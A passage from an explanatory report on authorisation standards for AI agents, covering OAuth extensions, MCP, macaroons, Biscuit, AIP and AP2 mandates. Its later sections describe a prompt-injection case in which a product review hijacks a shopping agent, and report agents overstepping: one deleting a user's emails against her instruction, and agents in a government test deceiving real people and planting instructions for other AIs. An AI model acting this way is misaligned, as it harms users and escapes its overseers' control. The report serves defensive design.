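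They illustrate their method with a user who asks for an agent to have read and write access to directories about "projectAlpha" but no access to financial folders. A language model turns this request into a formal policy that lists the permitted directories and explicitly denies the folder `financials2023`. The user reviews the policy, corrects it if necessary and approves it. Conventional software then enforces the rules.

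When the model translates the user's instructions into a policy, it might miss a financial folder with an unusual name, and the user might not notice the gap if the policy is long. An attacker could also use prompt injection to make the model write broader rules than the user wanted. Even a correct policy may become wrong when someone adds new folders. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the choice of scope may depend on a model. A valid signature on the token does not protect the user if the model chose the wrong scope.

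The user's review is supposed to catch these errors, but consent fatigue, which South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue", can weaken it. They recommend using fixed rules for common situations and asking the user only when an action is unusual or sensitive. Someone still has to decide which actions qualify. If too many do, Alice approves everything by habit, and if too few do, the agent may do something serious without asking. South and colleagues also suggest User-Managed Access, an extension of OAuth that would let Alice set rules for all her agents in one place, which might reduce the number of questions.

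South and colleagues propose a design and give good reasons to think that existing login and permission standards can hold the information a shop would need about an agent. They do not show how well the system would work for real users, and they leave the reliability of the translation step to future work. Their argument about prompt fatigue draws on research into security staff who face too many alerts, rather than measurements of how users of AI agents behave.

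### Adding an amount and a merchant

The missing $500 limit has a more direct solution. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), added a field called `authorization_details`, which can describe a permission much more precisely than a scope. Their examples come largely from banking, such as a transfer of €123.50 to a named merchant. For Alice's purchase, the agent might request this:

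```json
[
  {
    "type": "https://shop.example/purchase",
    "actions": ["buy"],
    "locations": ["https://orders.shop.example"],
    "merchant": "Shop Example",
    "maxAmount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "499.99" },
    "maxOrders": 1
  }
]
```

The standard defines the first three fields. The shop would have to define the others as part of its "purchase" type. The authorisation server rejects the request if it contains an unknown type or field. Otherwise it shows the details to Alice, and if she agrees, it issues a token tied to those details. The ordering system then has to enforce the limits. Without `maxOrders`, or a similar rule, an agent could place several $450 orders before the token expired.

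The bank transfer example assumes that the user already knows the amount and the merchant. Alice's agent may still be searching for both. If she wants to approve the exact purchase, the agent has to interrupt her when it finds an offer. If she approves a maximum in advance, the agent can continue alone but could spend up to that maximum on a poor choice. The request above also covers only one shop, so an agent comparing ten shops would need approval from each shop's authorisation server. Signed mandates, which Alice could give the agent before it picks a seller, are meant to avoid this.

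Because each service defines its own types, a server has no standard way to tell whether one request covers more than another. Permission to write to a file may include permission to read it on one service but not on another. To check whether a new request stays within what Alice approved, a server needs rules specific to that request's type. An agent may also lack information about which types an unfamiliar shop uses. In the June draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, Zehavi (2026) proposes that servers publish descriptions of their types so that clients no longer depend on private agreements.

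Precise limits are much better evidence of what Alice authorised than a general permission to order is, but they are no evidence that the agent is loyal.

### Tying the token to a key

The token can be as precise as Alice likes, but a bearer token still works for anyone who steals it. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449), tie the token to a private key that stays with the agent:

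1. The agent creates a key pair. When it asks for an access token, it sends the public key in a short message, called a DPoP proof, that it has signed with the private key.
2. The authorisation server checks the signature and ties the new token to the public key.
3. The agent makes a fresh proof for every request. This proof includes the type of request, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the access token. The shop may also require a nonce, an unpredictable value that it has just given the agent.
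4. The shop checks the signature and compares the proof with the request it received. It also confirms that the key in the proof is the one tied to the token.

A thief who has only the token cannot make a valid proof. If he also copies a proof, he cannot use it at another address, and a shop that tracks the identifiers will reject it the second time. This also protects Alice from dishonest shops. Her agent has to send its token to each shop it orders from, and a dishonest shop could try the token elsewhere. The `aud` field should prevent that, but according to Fett and colleagues, many organisations have found it too cumbersome to issue a separate token for each service.

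DPoP protects less of the request than the HTTP signatures that agents can use to identify themselves. A standard DPoP proof does not cover the contents of the order, such as the price, and relies on the encrypted connection to keep them intact. From the proof, the shop learns only that the sender has the same key as whoever obtained the token, not who owns that key.

An attacker who controls the agent does not need to steal its token or key. Malicious code running inside a web application can use the application's key to make valid proofs, and Fett and colleagues see no practical defence against this within DPoP. Prompt injection gets round DPoP in much the same way.

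### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

An agent often reaches these authorisation systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language-model applications to outside tools and data. For example, a shop could run an MCP server that offers agents a tool for placing orders. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

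The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) states that authorisation is still optional in the current version, released on 28 July 2026. Servers that offer it over the web should use the protocol's version of OAuth 2.1. If Alice's agent contacts such a server without a token, the server refuses the request and returns an address where the agent can find out which authorisation server to use. The agent identifies itself to that authorisation server, preferably with a Client ID Metadata Document, and sends Alice's browser through the authorisation-code flow. The agent must name the MCP server where it will use the token. That MCP server must reject tokens meant for any other service, and it must not pass Alice's token on.

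The July revision also requires the agent to check which authorisation server sent a response, when the response identifies it. An agent that deals with dozens of servers could otherwise send a code issued by one server to another. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that an agent must not send its credentials for one authorisation server to any other.

The core specification uses bearer tokens. It does not list Token Exchange, Rich Authorization Requests or DPoP among its standards, though developers can add mechanisms through optional extensions. A shop can therefore follow the core rules without receiving a token that names Alice and her agent separately, contains a spending limit or cannot be used if stolen.

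The rules for choosing scopes are meant to keep permissions small, but they rely on each server's developer to do so. A server should name the scope it needs when it refuses a request. If it doesn't, the agent should ask for every scope on the server's published list, which is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use but is up to the developer. If the agent later needs another permission, it should ask for a new token that combines the new scope with the ones it requested before. This prevents it from losing access halfway through a task, but permissions tend to accumulate. Each increase may also bring another question for Alice, so under the specification, servers should request everything an operation needs at once.

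The best measurement of how many servers use OAuth comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find 28,715 possible MCP servers, then sent each one an opening request. This left 7,973 live servers:

| Protection | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
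| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations, so the 40% without protection is less alarming than it looks. But one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system. Static keys can be adequate for a server with a single user, but they provide no standard way for many users to log in and consent. The study also measures the number of servers rather than their traffic, so a hobby project counts as much as a large shop.

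Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in detail and found at least one security flaw in each, 325 in total. In 96.6% of the servers, the process that lets clients register themselves automatically had flaws. These servers may not be typical, because the researchers could test only those that offered automatic registration and let outsiders complete a login.

Later studies are less clear. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 servers in July and found that 91.8% did not use OAuth. That figure includes servers with static tokens, and the sample was much smaller than Zhou and colleagues'. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, contacted 1,000 randomly chosen entries from the official MCP registry on 24 November, without credentials. Of these, 275 refused for lack of authorisation and 549 answered. The servers that answered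 may still have required authorisation to use their tools, because Wang and colleagues sent opening requests and asked some servers to list their tools, but did not try to use any. Four months after the July revision, 400 of the 549 responded only to older versions of the protocol.

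## Passing authority on to other agents

The tokens described so far cover a single agent that acts for Alice. Suppose the shop is a marketplace with many sellers. Alice's agent uses a price-comparison agent from compare.example to find the best offer. The comparison agent finds the item at $425 and calls a payment agent at another company, pay.example, which places the order and pays. The shop receives an order from a company that Alice may never have heard of.

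These grants form a delegation chain. Alice is safe only if each agent passes on the authority it has or less, a rule called attenuation. If Aᵢ is the set of requests that the agent at step i may make, the rule is:

Aᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Aᵢ

Let A₀ be the set of all orders Alice could place from her account. Her agent may place only orders under $500 (A₁), the comparison agent may place only orders for item 12 under $500 (A₂), and the payment agent may place only orders for item 12 at $425 or less (A₃).

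A simple way to guarantee the rule is to allow each step only to add conditions. If cᵢ is the condition added at step i, then Aₙ = {r ∈ A₀ : c₁(r) and c₂(r) and … and cₙ(r)}. An extra condition can remove requests from the set but never add any. Nobody then has to work out which of two descriptions of authority is wider, and OAuth has no standard way to do that for its detailed permission requests.

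The rule applies to each request separately, so it does not limit total spending. If the comparison agent passes its $425 permission to two payment agents, each can spend $425 within its authority, for a total of $850. Preventing this requires someone to count the orders, and usually only the shop can do that.

An authorisation server that issues a new token at each step can check attenuation itself, but the shop then has to rely on the server's check. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), an individual draft addressed to the WIMSE working group, lists ten requirements without proposing a solution. The first goes beyond a check by the server, requiring that any relying party can confirm, from the authority it receives, that no step exceeded the authority of the one before.

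### A list of agents without limits

After a series of token exchanges, the payment agent's token might record the chain in nested `act` fields:

```json
{
  "sub": "customer-48213",
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://pay.example/payment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://compare.example/price-agent",
      "act": {
        "sub": "spiffe://provider.example/shopping-agent"
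      }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, and the innermost identifies the agent that Alice instructed. Jones and colleagues call the earlier actors "informational only" and forbid the shop to use them in access decisions. The shop may consider only the current actor, which is the payment agent, and the token's top-level fields, such as its scope. A shop that follows the standard therefore cannot refuse the order because it distrusts compare.example, an earlier actor in the chain.

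The token also has only one scope, which does not show what the comparison agent was allowed to do, so the shop cannot tell whether that agent passed on only the authority it had or acquired more along the way. The authorisation server writes the history, and the agents do not have to sign their steps. If the chain passes through several servers, each later one has to decide whether to trust the history it received.

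To make the history more dependable, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, June 2026 draft) defines six profiles for preserving and checking a chain of actors across successive exchanges, with different amounts of disclosure. A reliable list of actors would help the shop find out who took part, but it would not limit what each of them may do.

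### How a macaroon enforces the limits

A macaroon is a token whose holder can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, most of them at Google, designed it for cloud services in *Macaroons* (2014). The design relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Without the key, nobody can compute the code for a new message, and the code does not reveal the key.

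The shop has a secret root key K, and the macaroon begins with a public identifier, id, that lets the shop find K again. Each code then becomes the key for the next one:

| Who receives the token | Newest caveat | Signature in the token |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet; the shop is still preparing it | None | s₀ = HMAC(K, id) |
| Alice's agent | c₁: amount < 500 USD | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁) |
| Comparison agent | c₂: item = 12 | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂) |
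| Payment agent | c₃: amount ≤ 425 USD | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, c₃) |

1. After Alice approves the limit, the shop computes s₀ and s₁. It sends her agent the identifier, c₁ and s₁, but not s₀.
2. Alice's agent adds c₂ and uses s₁ as the key to compute s₂. It passes on the identifier, both caveats and s₂.
3. The comparison agent adds c₃ in the same way and sends the payment agent all three caveats with s₃.
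4. The payment agent attaches this macaroon to the order. The shop starts from K, recomputes the whole sequence and compares the result with s₃. It then checks the order against every caveat.

Suppose the payment agent tries to spend $480. To delete c₃, it would need s₂, the signature for the shorter list. It would also need s₂ to replace c₃ with a higher limit. But it has only s₃, and cannot compute s₂ from s₃. It can add a fourth caveat, "amount ≤ 480 USD", and compute a valid s₄ = HMAC(s₃, c₄), but the shop still enforces the $425 limit.

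The mathematics prevents an agent from widening its authority, but the agent can still pass on all the authority it has. The comparison agent could hand over its own macaroon, with s₂, and let the payment agent spend up to $499.99. A macaroon also does not record who added each caveat, and anyone who holds it can use it, because it is a bearer token.

Birgisson and colleagues offer a way to reduce these risks by letting a caveat demand evidence from someone other than the shop, such as a service that asks Alice to confirm the purchase. The payment agent then has to get a second macaroon, called a discharge, from that service and send both macaroons to the shop. The agent first ties the discharge to the main macaroon, which stops a dishonest recipient from using the discharge with another token. A caveat can also require a signature from a particular private key, much as DPoP does.

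A harder limitation is that checking a macaroon requires K, and anyone who has K can make a new macaroon with no caveats. This matters if pay.example wants to confirm that the shop issued this authority before putting up its own money. Birgisson and colleagues accepted this drawback for speed. On their test server, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA public-key signature took 458.

### Checking a chain without the secret key

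Biscuit also lets holders add restrictions, but it uses public-key signatures. Its specification, *Biscuit, a bearer token with offline attenuation and decentralized verification*, defines a token as a series of blocks. The shop uses its private key to sign the first block, which contains the basic rights. A holder can add blocks of checks, signing each with a temporary key that the holder should destroy after use. Anyone with the shop's public key can verify the whole token but cannot forge one, so the payment company could check Alice's authority before it pays.

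Biscuit's rules use a version of Datalog, a logic language in which a program derives conclusions from stated facts. The language can express conditions such as "the amount is at most 425 and the time is before 10.15". But an agent could also use it to add a block that contains a new right instead of a restriction. In the specification's example, the first block gives the right to read `file1`, and a later holder adds the right to read `file2`. By default, the verifier accepts rights only from the first block or from the verifier itself, so its check ignores the second right. A developer can configure the verifier to trust other blocks, so a careless setting could let an agent give itself new rights.

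The ordinary Biscuit is still a bearer token and does not establish which company runs each agent.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026), short for Agent Identity Protocol, adds identities to Biscuit. Prakash turned his design into an Internet-Draft, *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*, last updated in August. *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) and *Agent Identity Protocol* (Cao and Arango Gutierrez, 2026) are separate proposals with the same name.

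A long-lived agent in AIP has an identifier linked to a web domain, where its operator publishes its public key. For a helper that exists for a few minutes, the public key itself can be the identifier. A single grant can use an ordinary signed token. A longer chain uses Biscuit, with three kinds of block:

- The first block names the person or system that starts the chain. It sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum number of further delegations.
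- Each delegation block names the agent that passes on authority and the one that receives it. It can narrow the permissions and must state a purpose.
- An optional completion block records a hash of the result and what the work cost.

In Prakash's worked example, a user's system allows an orchestrating agent to search and to send email for 30 minutes, with a budget of $5. The orchestrator passes only the search permission, with a budget of $1, to a research agent at another organisation. When the research agent contacts a search service, the service fetches the original issuer's public key, verifies the signatures of both blocks and applies the limits.

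Prakash built working versions in Python and Rust, and his measurements suggest that speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid public-key chains. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to the token. With five delegations, the token stayed under 2.5 kilobytes and verification took 0.745 milliseconds in Rust. In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, creating, delegating and checking tokens took an average of 2.35 milliseconds out of a total of about 2.7 seconds. All the tests ran on one computer, so the figures don't include network delays.

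AIP rejected all 600 attack attempts in the security test, but these were six attacks repeated 100 times each, so the result is less informative than it appears. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six. The two they missed, delegating too many times and leaving the purpose blank, break rules that AIP itself introduces. A stated purpose is also weak evidence, since an agent can satisfy the rule with any text.

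The ban on wider permissions, which Prakash describes as a cryptographic guarantee, also depends on the service. The signatures stop an agent from removing blocks, but the service still has to run the checks in them. He acknowledges that AIP cannot protect anyone from a service that skips those checks. AIP also doesn't prevent an agent from misusing a tool it is allowed to use.

The budget caps each token separately and is not a running balance, so AIP would not catch the two payment agents that spend $850 between them. The completion block could reveal the problem afterwards if both agents reported honestly, but by default each agent reports on its own work.

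### Who answers for the other agents

Even when every agent in the chain keeps to its limits, it is unclear who is responsible to Alice for a mistake. Suppose the payment agent pays the wrong seller. Alice has no contract with pay.example and may not know that it was involved. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), treats delegation as a transfer of responsibility as well as authority.

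Under the proposal, liability would follow the contracts. If A delegates a job to B, and B delegates part of it to C, A holds B responsible for the whole job, and B seeks compensation from C for C's part. B also has to check C's work and pass on signed evidence that it did so. If something went wrong, Alice would complain to her provider, which would seek compensation from compare.example, which would in turn seek it from pay.example.

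Long chains make this harder, because no user can inspect every agent involved. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept responsibility for everything downstream or stop and ask the user for new authority. With a firebreak at her agent, Alice would not need to investigate the payment company. Since software cannot pay compensation, a company would have to guarantee the agent's promise, perhaps with insurance.

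They suggest setting the technical limits with Delegation Capability Tokens built on macaroons or Biscuit. In their example, a token lets an agent read one Google Drive folder and do nothing else. They also suggest separate rules for which permissions an agent may pass on, since an agent that can place an order competently may be a poor judge of other agents. An outside verifier could approve a transfer of permissions before it happens.

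Tomašev and colleagues offer these as illustrations and do not test them. Their most useful warning is that small misunderstandings of the original request may add up along a chain of agents, even when each instruction looks acceptable on its own. None of the tokens in this section can be used to detect this. For example, Alice might want a replacement part for her dishwasher, and the last agent might buy a cheaper part of the same name that does not fit. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests or ask a person, though too many questions would bring back consent fatigue.

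### Crossing from one company to another

Several extensions to OAuth carry authority through longer chains, but they depend on trust set up in advance. Transaction tokens, for example, work inside one company. When a request arrives from outside, a token service replaces its access token with a short-lived signed token that carries the user's identity and the transaction details between the company's internal services. A draft for agents adds fields for the agent and its principal. Prakash, who is promoting a competing design, considers this a good solution within one domain, but objects that a service further down the chain receives the same authority as the one that called it.

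Identity chaining connects two domains. For Alice's order, the payment agent would request a signed grant addressed to the shop's authorisation server from an authorisation server at pay.example. The agent would then present the grant to the shop's server, which must already trust the server at pay.example. The shop's server would apply the shop's own rules and either issue an access token, possibly with narrower authority, or refuse.

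The identity assertion authorisation grant, known as ID-JAG, applies the same pattern to workplaces. Employees often reach many outside applications through one company login. The login provider can issue a grant that lets one application connect to another for an employee. The company's administrator decides in advance which connections to allow, so employees don't have to approve each one. Alice has no administrator when she shops for herself, so the scheme would suit her employer's purchasing department better.

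Information can be lost each time one token is exchanged for another. A grant may be tied to the agent's private key, but *Standardize act across assertion grants and JWT access tokens* warns that if the new access token omits this link, the service cannot check that the sender has the key. The new token is then a bearer token, which a thief can use without the key, unlike the original grant. McGuinness proposes a common structure for the `act` field in grants, access tokens and transaction tokens, which would at least give servers a consistent way to keep a record of who is acting.

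Reece argues that no widely deployed mechanism yet lets a shop check a narrowing chain from an unfamiliar organisation on its own. Fetching the organisation's public key is easy to automate, as Web Bot Auth shows, but the shop also has to know whose key it is. Reece concedes that no technical method removes this problem the first time the shop deals with an organisation. A shop that has verified pay.example once can rely on that check later, even when the company changes its keys, provided the company uses the old key to sign the new one.

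Some purchases may need Alice's approval at the last moment. Reece wants the delegated authority itself to include that requirement so that no agent in the chain can drop it. Two independent projects, EMILIA and OASNT, have built parts of this. Both can tie a human's approval to one exact action, but neither yet carries the requirement through the chain. Reece suspects that current token formats are the obstacle. Reece also reports having an implementation that covers all ten requirements, but has not published its details.

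All of these checks rely on the agent having no other means of access. If the payment agent also has Alice's shop password, it can log in as her instead of using its $425 token. The token would still pass every check, but the shop couldn't use it to learn anything about an order placed with the password.

### Withdrawing authority

Suppose Alice's agent receives a one-hour token at 2.00 a.m. and passes a narrower version down the chain. At 2.10 she changes her mind and cancels. The payment agent sends its order at 2.14. Whether the shop accepts it depends on how the shop learns about cancellations:

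| Method | What the shop does | Longest delay after Alice cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | Checks the time in the token | The rest of the token's life |
| Direct status check | Asks the issuer about each token | Almost none, if the issuer is reachable |
| Status list | Consults a list it fetched earlier | The wait for the next updated list |
| Fresh proof | Requires a second, very short-lived token | The rest of the proof's life |
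| Cascading withdrawal | Rejects everything that descends from the cancelled grant | The time the cancellation takes to reach the shop |

With expiry alone, the shop accepts the order and would keep accepting others until 3.00. AIP takes this approach, with tokens that last less than an hour, and Prakash leaves a full cancellation system to a later version. The delay can also grow along a chain of token exchanges. If three servers each issue a one-hour token just before the previous one expires, the last token can still work almost three hours after the first was issued, unless the servers carry the original expiry time forward. A macaroon or Biscuit avoids this because the first time limit stays in the token.

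A direct status check stops the order at 2.14. But the issuer has to be online for every request, and it learns where Alice's agents are shopping. IETF's *Token Status List (TSL)* (2026) reduces both problems by putting the status of many tokens in one list that the shop can download, so the issuer no longer sees which token the shop is checking. But if the shop fetches a new list every fifteen minutes, at 2.00 and 2.15, it learns of Alice's cancellation one minute too late to stop the order.

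Macaroons allow a compromise between expiry and status checks. Alice's agent can add a caveat that requires fresh proof from a revocation service, and each proof might last only a minute. The order at 2.14 then fails because the service stopped issuing proofs at 2.10. The drawback is that another service must stay available while the agents work.

Reece treats the conflict between checking offline and cancelling quickly as unavoidable. The shop should know how old its information is and, if the information is too old, refuse the request. A shop could reasonably accept an hour-old list for a price query and insist on a direct check before it takes $425.

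Alice may want to drop one agent and keep the rest. Every block in a Biscuit has its own revocation identifier, and a token carries the identifiers of all its blocks. If the shop rejects the identifier of the block that Alice's agent added for the comparison agent, it also rejects the payment agent's token, which contains the same block, but Alice's own agent can continue. With macaroons, the shop can delete the stored root key, but that cancels every token made from it.

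Cascading a cancellation is harder when two delegation chains share an agent. Alice's brother might use the same payment agent, and her cancellation should not interrupt his order. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that treats delegations as links in a graph. VERA removes the cancelled link but keeps access to a shared agent if another independent path to it remains valid. The shop still has to match each order to the right path, or the payment agent could use the brother's authority to complete Alice's cancelled purchase.

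Tomašev and colleagues also propose triggering cascades automatically when an agent's reputation suddenly drops or monitoring software flags its behaviour. This could stop an attack while Alice is asleep, but a false alarm about one agent could also halt honest work throughout the chain.

An agent can also continue work that needs no further permission. After Alice cancels the token, the comparison agent may keep searching and charging for its time until someone tells it to stop. If the payment agent had placed the order at 2.09, cancelling the token would not undo the purchase. Alice would have to cancel the order with the shop or send the item back.

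## When an authorised agent is hijacked or oversteps

Alice goes to bed while her agent looks for the item at under $500. On a marketplace it reads a page of customer reviews, and one review contains a paragraph written for AI agents. The agent follows that paragraph and orders a $480 product she never asked for, from the seller who posted the review. The marketplace checks the order before accepting it:

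| What the marketplace checks | Result |
|---|---|
| The provider's signature on the request | Valid, because the provider's agent sent it |
| The access token | Valid, and it names both Alice and the agent |
| Proof of the key tied to the token | Valid, because the agent has the key |
| The spending limit | $480 is under $500 |

The order passes because none of these checks covers why the agent chose this product. A token limited to the right item would have blocked the order, but the attacker could then have steered the agent towards a worse seller or a higher price for that item.

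### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named this kind of failure in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code. It had permission to write to a system folder because it recorded usage statistics there, and the company's billing file was in the same folder. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system let it overwrite the bills. The compiler was a deputy that used one party's authority to carry out another's instructions.

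Alice's agent is in the same position, with authority from Alice and an instruction from a stranger. Hardy's remedy was to make whoever names a file also supply the permission to use it. Macaroons and Biscuits follow this approach, since the permission travels with the request. They help less with a language model, which receives Alice's request, its provider's instructions and the text of the review as one sequence of text. Hardy's compiler could have kept the user's permissions apart from its own because it received them through different channels. Developers label the parts of the sequence and train models to ignore orders in web pages, but the labels can't guarantee that a model will do so. The agent also has to rely on some of the page's content to learn the price.

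Prompt injection exploits this weakness. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* for AP2, Google's scheme for purchases by agents, assumes that nobody can reliably prevent such attacks and treats every agent as a potential attacker. This caution is reasonable even though models are getting better at resisting the attacks, because an attacker can try many times, or try many users' agents once each. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A success rate that looks low in a test can therefore be too high for software that spends money.

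Signed payments do not remove the risk either. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test by Debi and colleagues on a shopping agent modelled on AP2's first version. Although the payment system used signed approvals, malicious content changed how the agent ranked products and caused it to leak user data.

### Overstepping without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its instructions when nobody has interfered with it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her main email inbox to an agent running on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails. She could not stop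 it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

Yue says the agent lost her instruction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session fills that space, the agent's software compresses the earlier text. This is called context compaction, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that her inbox may have been large enough to trigger it. Yue had also removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something. This explanation rests on her own account. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails, but Yue's post, which Fortune (2026) quotes, describes watching the agent "speedrun deleting your inbox".

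In this case the agent's access was wider than its instructions. It could delete emails, and the only safeguard was an instruction in the model's context to wait. An OAuth scope that allowed reading but not deleting would have prevented the deletions even after that instruction was lost from the context. The weeks of good behaviour were weak evidence because the test inbox was too small to expose the problem.

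The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found more serious overstepping in July 2026. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a hacking exercise on a simulated network, which AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) gives the figure as 19 of 122 test cases, which confuses actions with runs and nearly doubles the rate.

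Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

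These numbers are a poor guide to how often a shopping agent would misbehave. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse and left internet access open so that the agents could download tools. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, though agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and AISI cannot yet say how far the agents believed that the situation was fictional.

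The incident shows that an agent may treat a permission as covering anything that helps with its task. AISI granted internet access for downloads, and the agents used it to deceive people. Some also planted instructions for other AI systems to find, which could have served as a prompt injection attack on somebody else's agent.

A shop usually cannot tell a hijacked agent from an overstepping one, because both send valid requests. Better filtering of web pages might have saved Alice her $480, but it would not have helped Yue. Limits that ordinary software enforces outside the model help in both cases.

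### Binding approval to one purchase

The main response to this problem is to require proof that the user approved the particular act, instead of relying on the agent's general permission. That proof can take the form of a mandate, which is a user's signed statement of what an agent may do in one task or transaction. Google announced AP2, a payment protocol based on mandates, in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is taking over the work of standardising AP2.

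AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work between the shopping agent, the shop, the shop's payment processor, a credential provider that holds the user's payment details, and a "trusted surface", the screen where the user approves. One company can take several of these roles. The approval screen must run on ordinary, predictable code, without a language model. If Alice is awake to approve the $425 offer, the purchase works like this:

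1. The shop draws up the final order, with the item and the price, and signs it.
2. The agent computes a hash of the signed order and puts it in two documents. The Checkout Mandate is for the shop. The Payment Mandate is for the payment companies, and also states the payee, the amount and the card.
3. The approval screen shows Alice the details. If she agrees, the system signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token for this order.
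5. The agent sends the Checkout Mandate and the payment token to the shop. The shop computes the hash of its latest version of the order and compares it with the hash in the mandate.
6. The shop's payment processor checks that the payment token belongs to this order and takes the payment. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt that refers to the mandate they accepted.

The main contents of Alice's Payment Mandate would be:

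```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.1",
  "transaction_id": "(hash of the signed order)",
  "payee": { "id": "shop-1", "name": "Shop Example" },
  "payment_amount": { "amount": 42500, "currency": "USD" },
  "payment_instrument": { "id": "card-1", "type": "card" },
  "exp": 1796464800
}
```

The amount is in cents. The expiry time, `exp`, is optional in AP2, so a careful provider has to add it. If a hijacked agent swaps the item or the shop raises the price after Alice has approved, the order's hash changes and the check fails. If the agent tries to pay somebody else, the payee no longer matches what she approved. The hash also lets a payment company link the payment to the order without seeing what Alice bought.

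AP2's *Agent Authorization* lets either Alice or her agent's provider sign in step 3. Alice can sign using a digital credential, such as an electronic version of her payment card, from an issuer that the shop trusts. Alternatively, the provider can sign with its own key after she gives her approval on the provider's screen. This is easier to set up, but the shop must trust the provider's claim that Alice approved. The provider must also keep the signing key out of the agent's reach, or a hijacked agent could approve its own purchases.

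### Approving a purchase in advance

If Alice is asleep, she cannot approve the final order. AP2 handles this with open mandates, which contain conditions instead of a finished order. She signs them before she leaves:

| Condition | What Alice might approve |
|---|---|
| Items | One unit of the item, in either of two colours |
| Shops and payees | Any of ten named shops |
| Amount | At most $499.99 |
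| Expiry | Two weeks from now |
| Agent's public key | Only her own shopping agent may use the mandate |

When the agent finds an offer, it signs a closed mandate for that order with its own key and sends it with the open mandate. The shop and the payment companies check Alice's approval, the agent's signature, and whether the order meets her conditions. They must refuse the order if they do not recognise a condition. If the shop is unsure what Alice wants, for instance because she did not name an exact product, it can ask her to come back and confirm.

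OAuth's detailed permission requests would have required Alice's approval at each shop separately, but one open mandate can cover all ten. The agent reveals only the conditions that a shop needs to check, so the shop need not learn which competitors were on the list. AP2 sends her maximum to the payment companies in the Payment Mandate, which makes it harder for a shop to raise its price to $499. That protection weakens if the shop processes its own payments.

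AP2 recommends giving a mandate the shortest expiry that still leaves the agent enough time. Its example, for a pair of limited-edition trainers at $199, sets a maximum of $200 and gives the agent one hour. An agent that waits for a price to fall may need weeks, which gives a hijacker just as long to exploit the mandate.

### Using the same mandate twice

The hash ties a closed mandate to one order, but does not by itself stop someone from submitting the same order again. An honest agent could do this by accident. If the shop's reply gets lost, the agent may assume the purchase failed and resend the request, and Alice pays $850. Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay identified this weakness in AP2's first version in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026). The specification required signatures and expiry times but did not require anyone to reject a mandate on its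 second use. They also warned that an attacker might copy a valid mandate from a system's logs, or redirect it to a different merchant.

Their fix is a separate verifier in front of the shop that makes two extra checks. It computes a hash of the circumstances in which someone is using the mandate,

H = SHA-256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope),

where ‖ joins the values together, and compares H with a hash that the signer put in the mandate. It also looks up a unique number in the mandate and rejects the request if it has seen that number before. It has to look up and record the number in a single step. Otherwise two copies that arrived at the same moment could both pass.

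Lan and colleagues simulated three kinds of attack to find out whether both checks were necessary:

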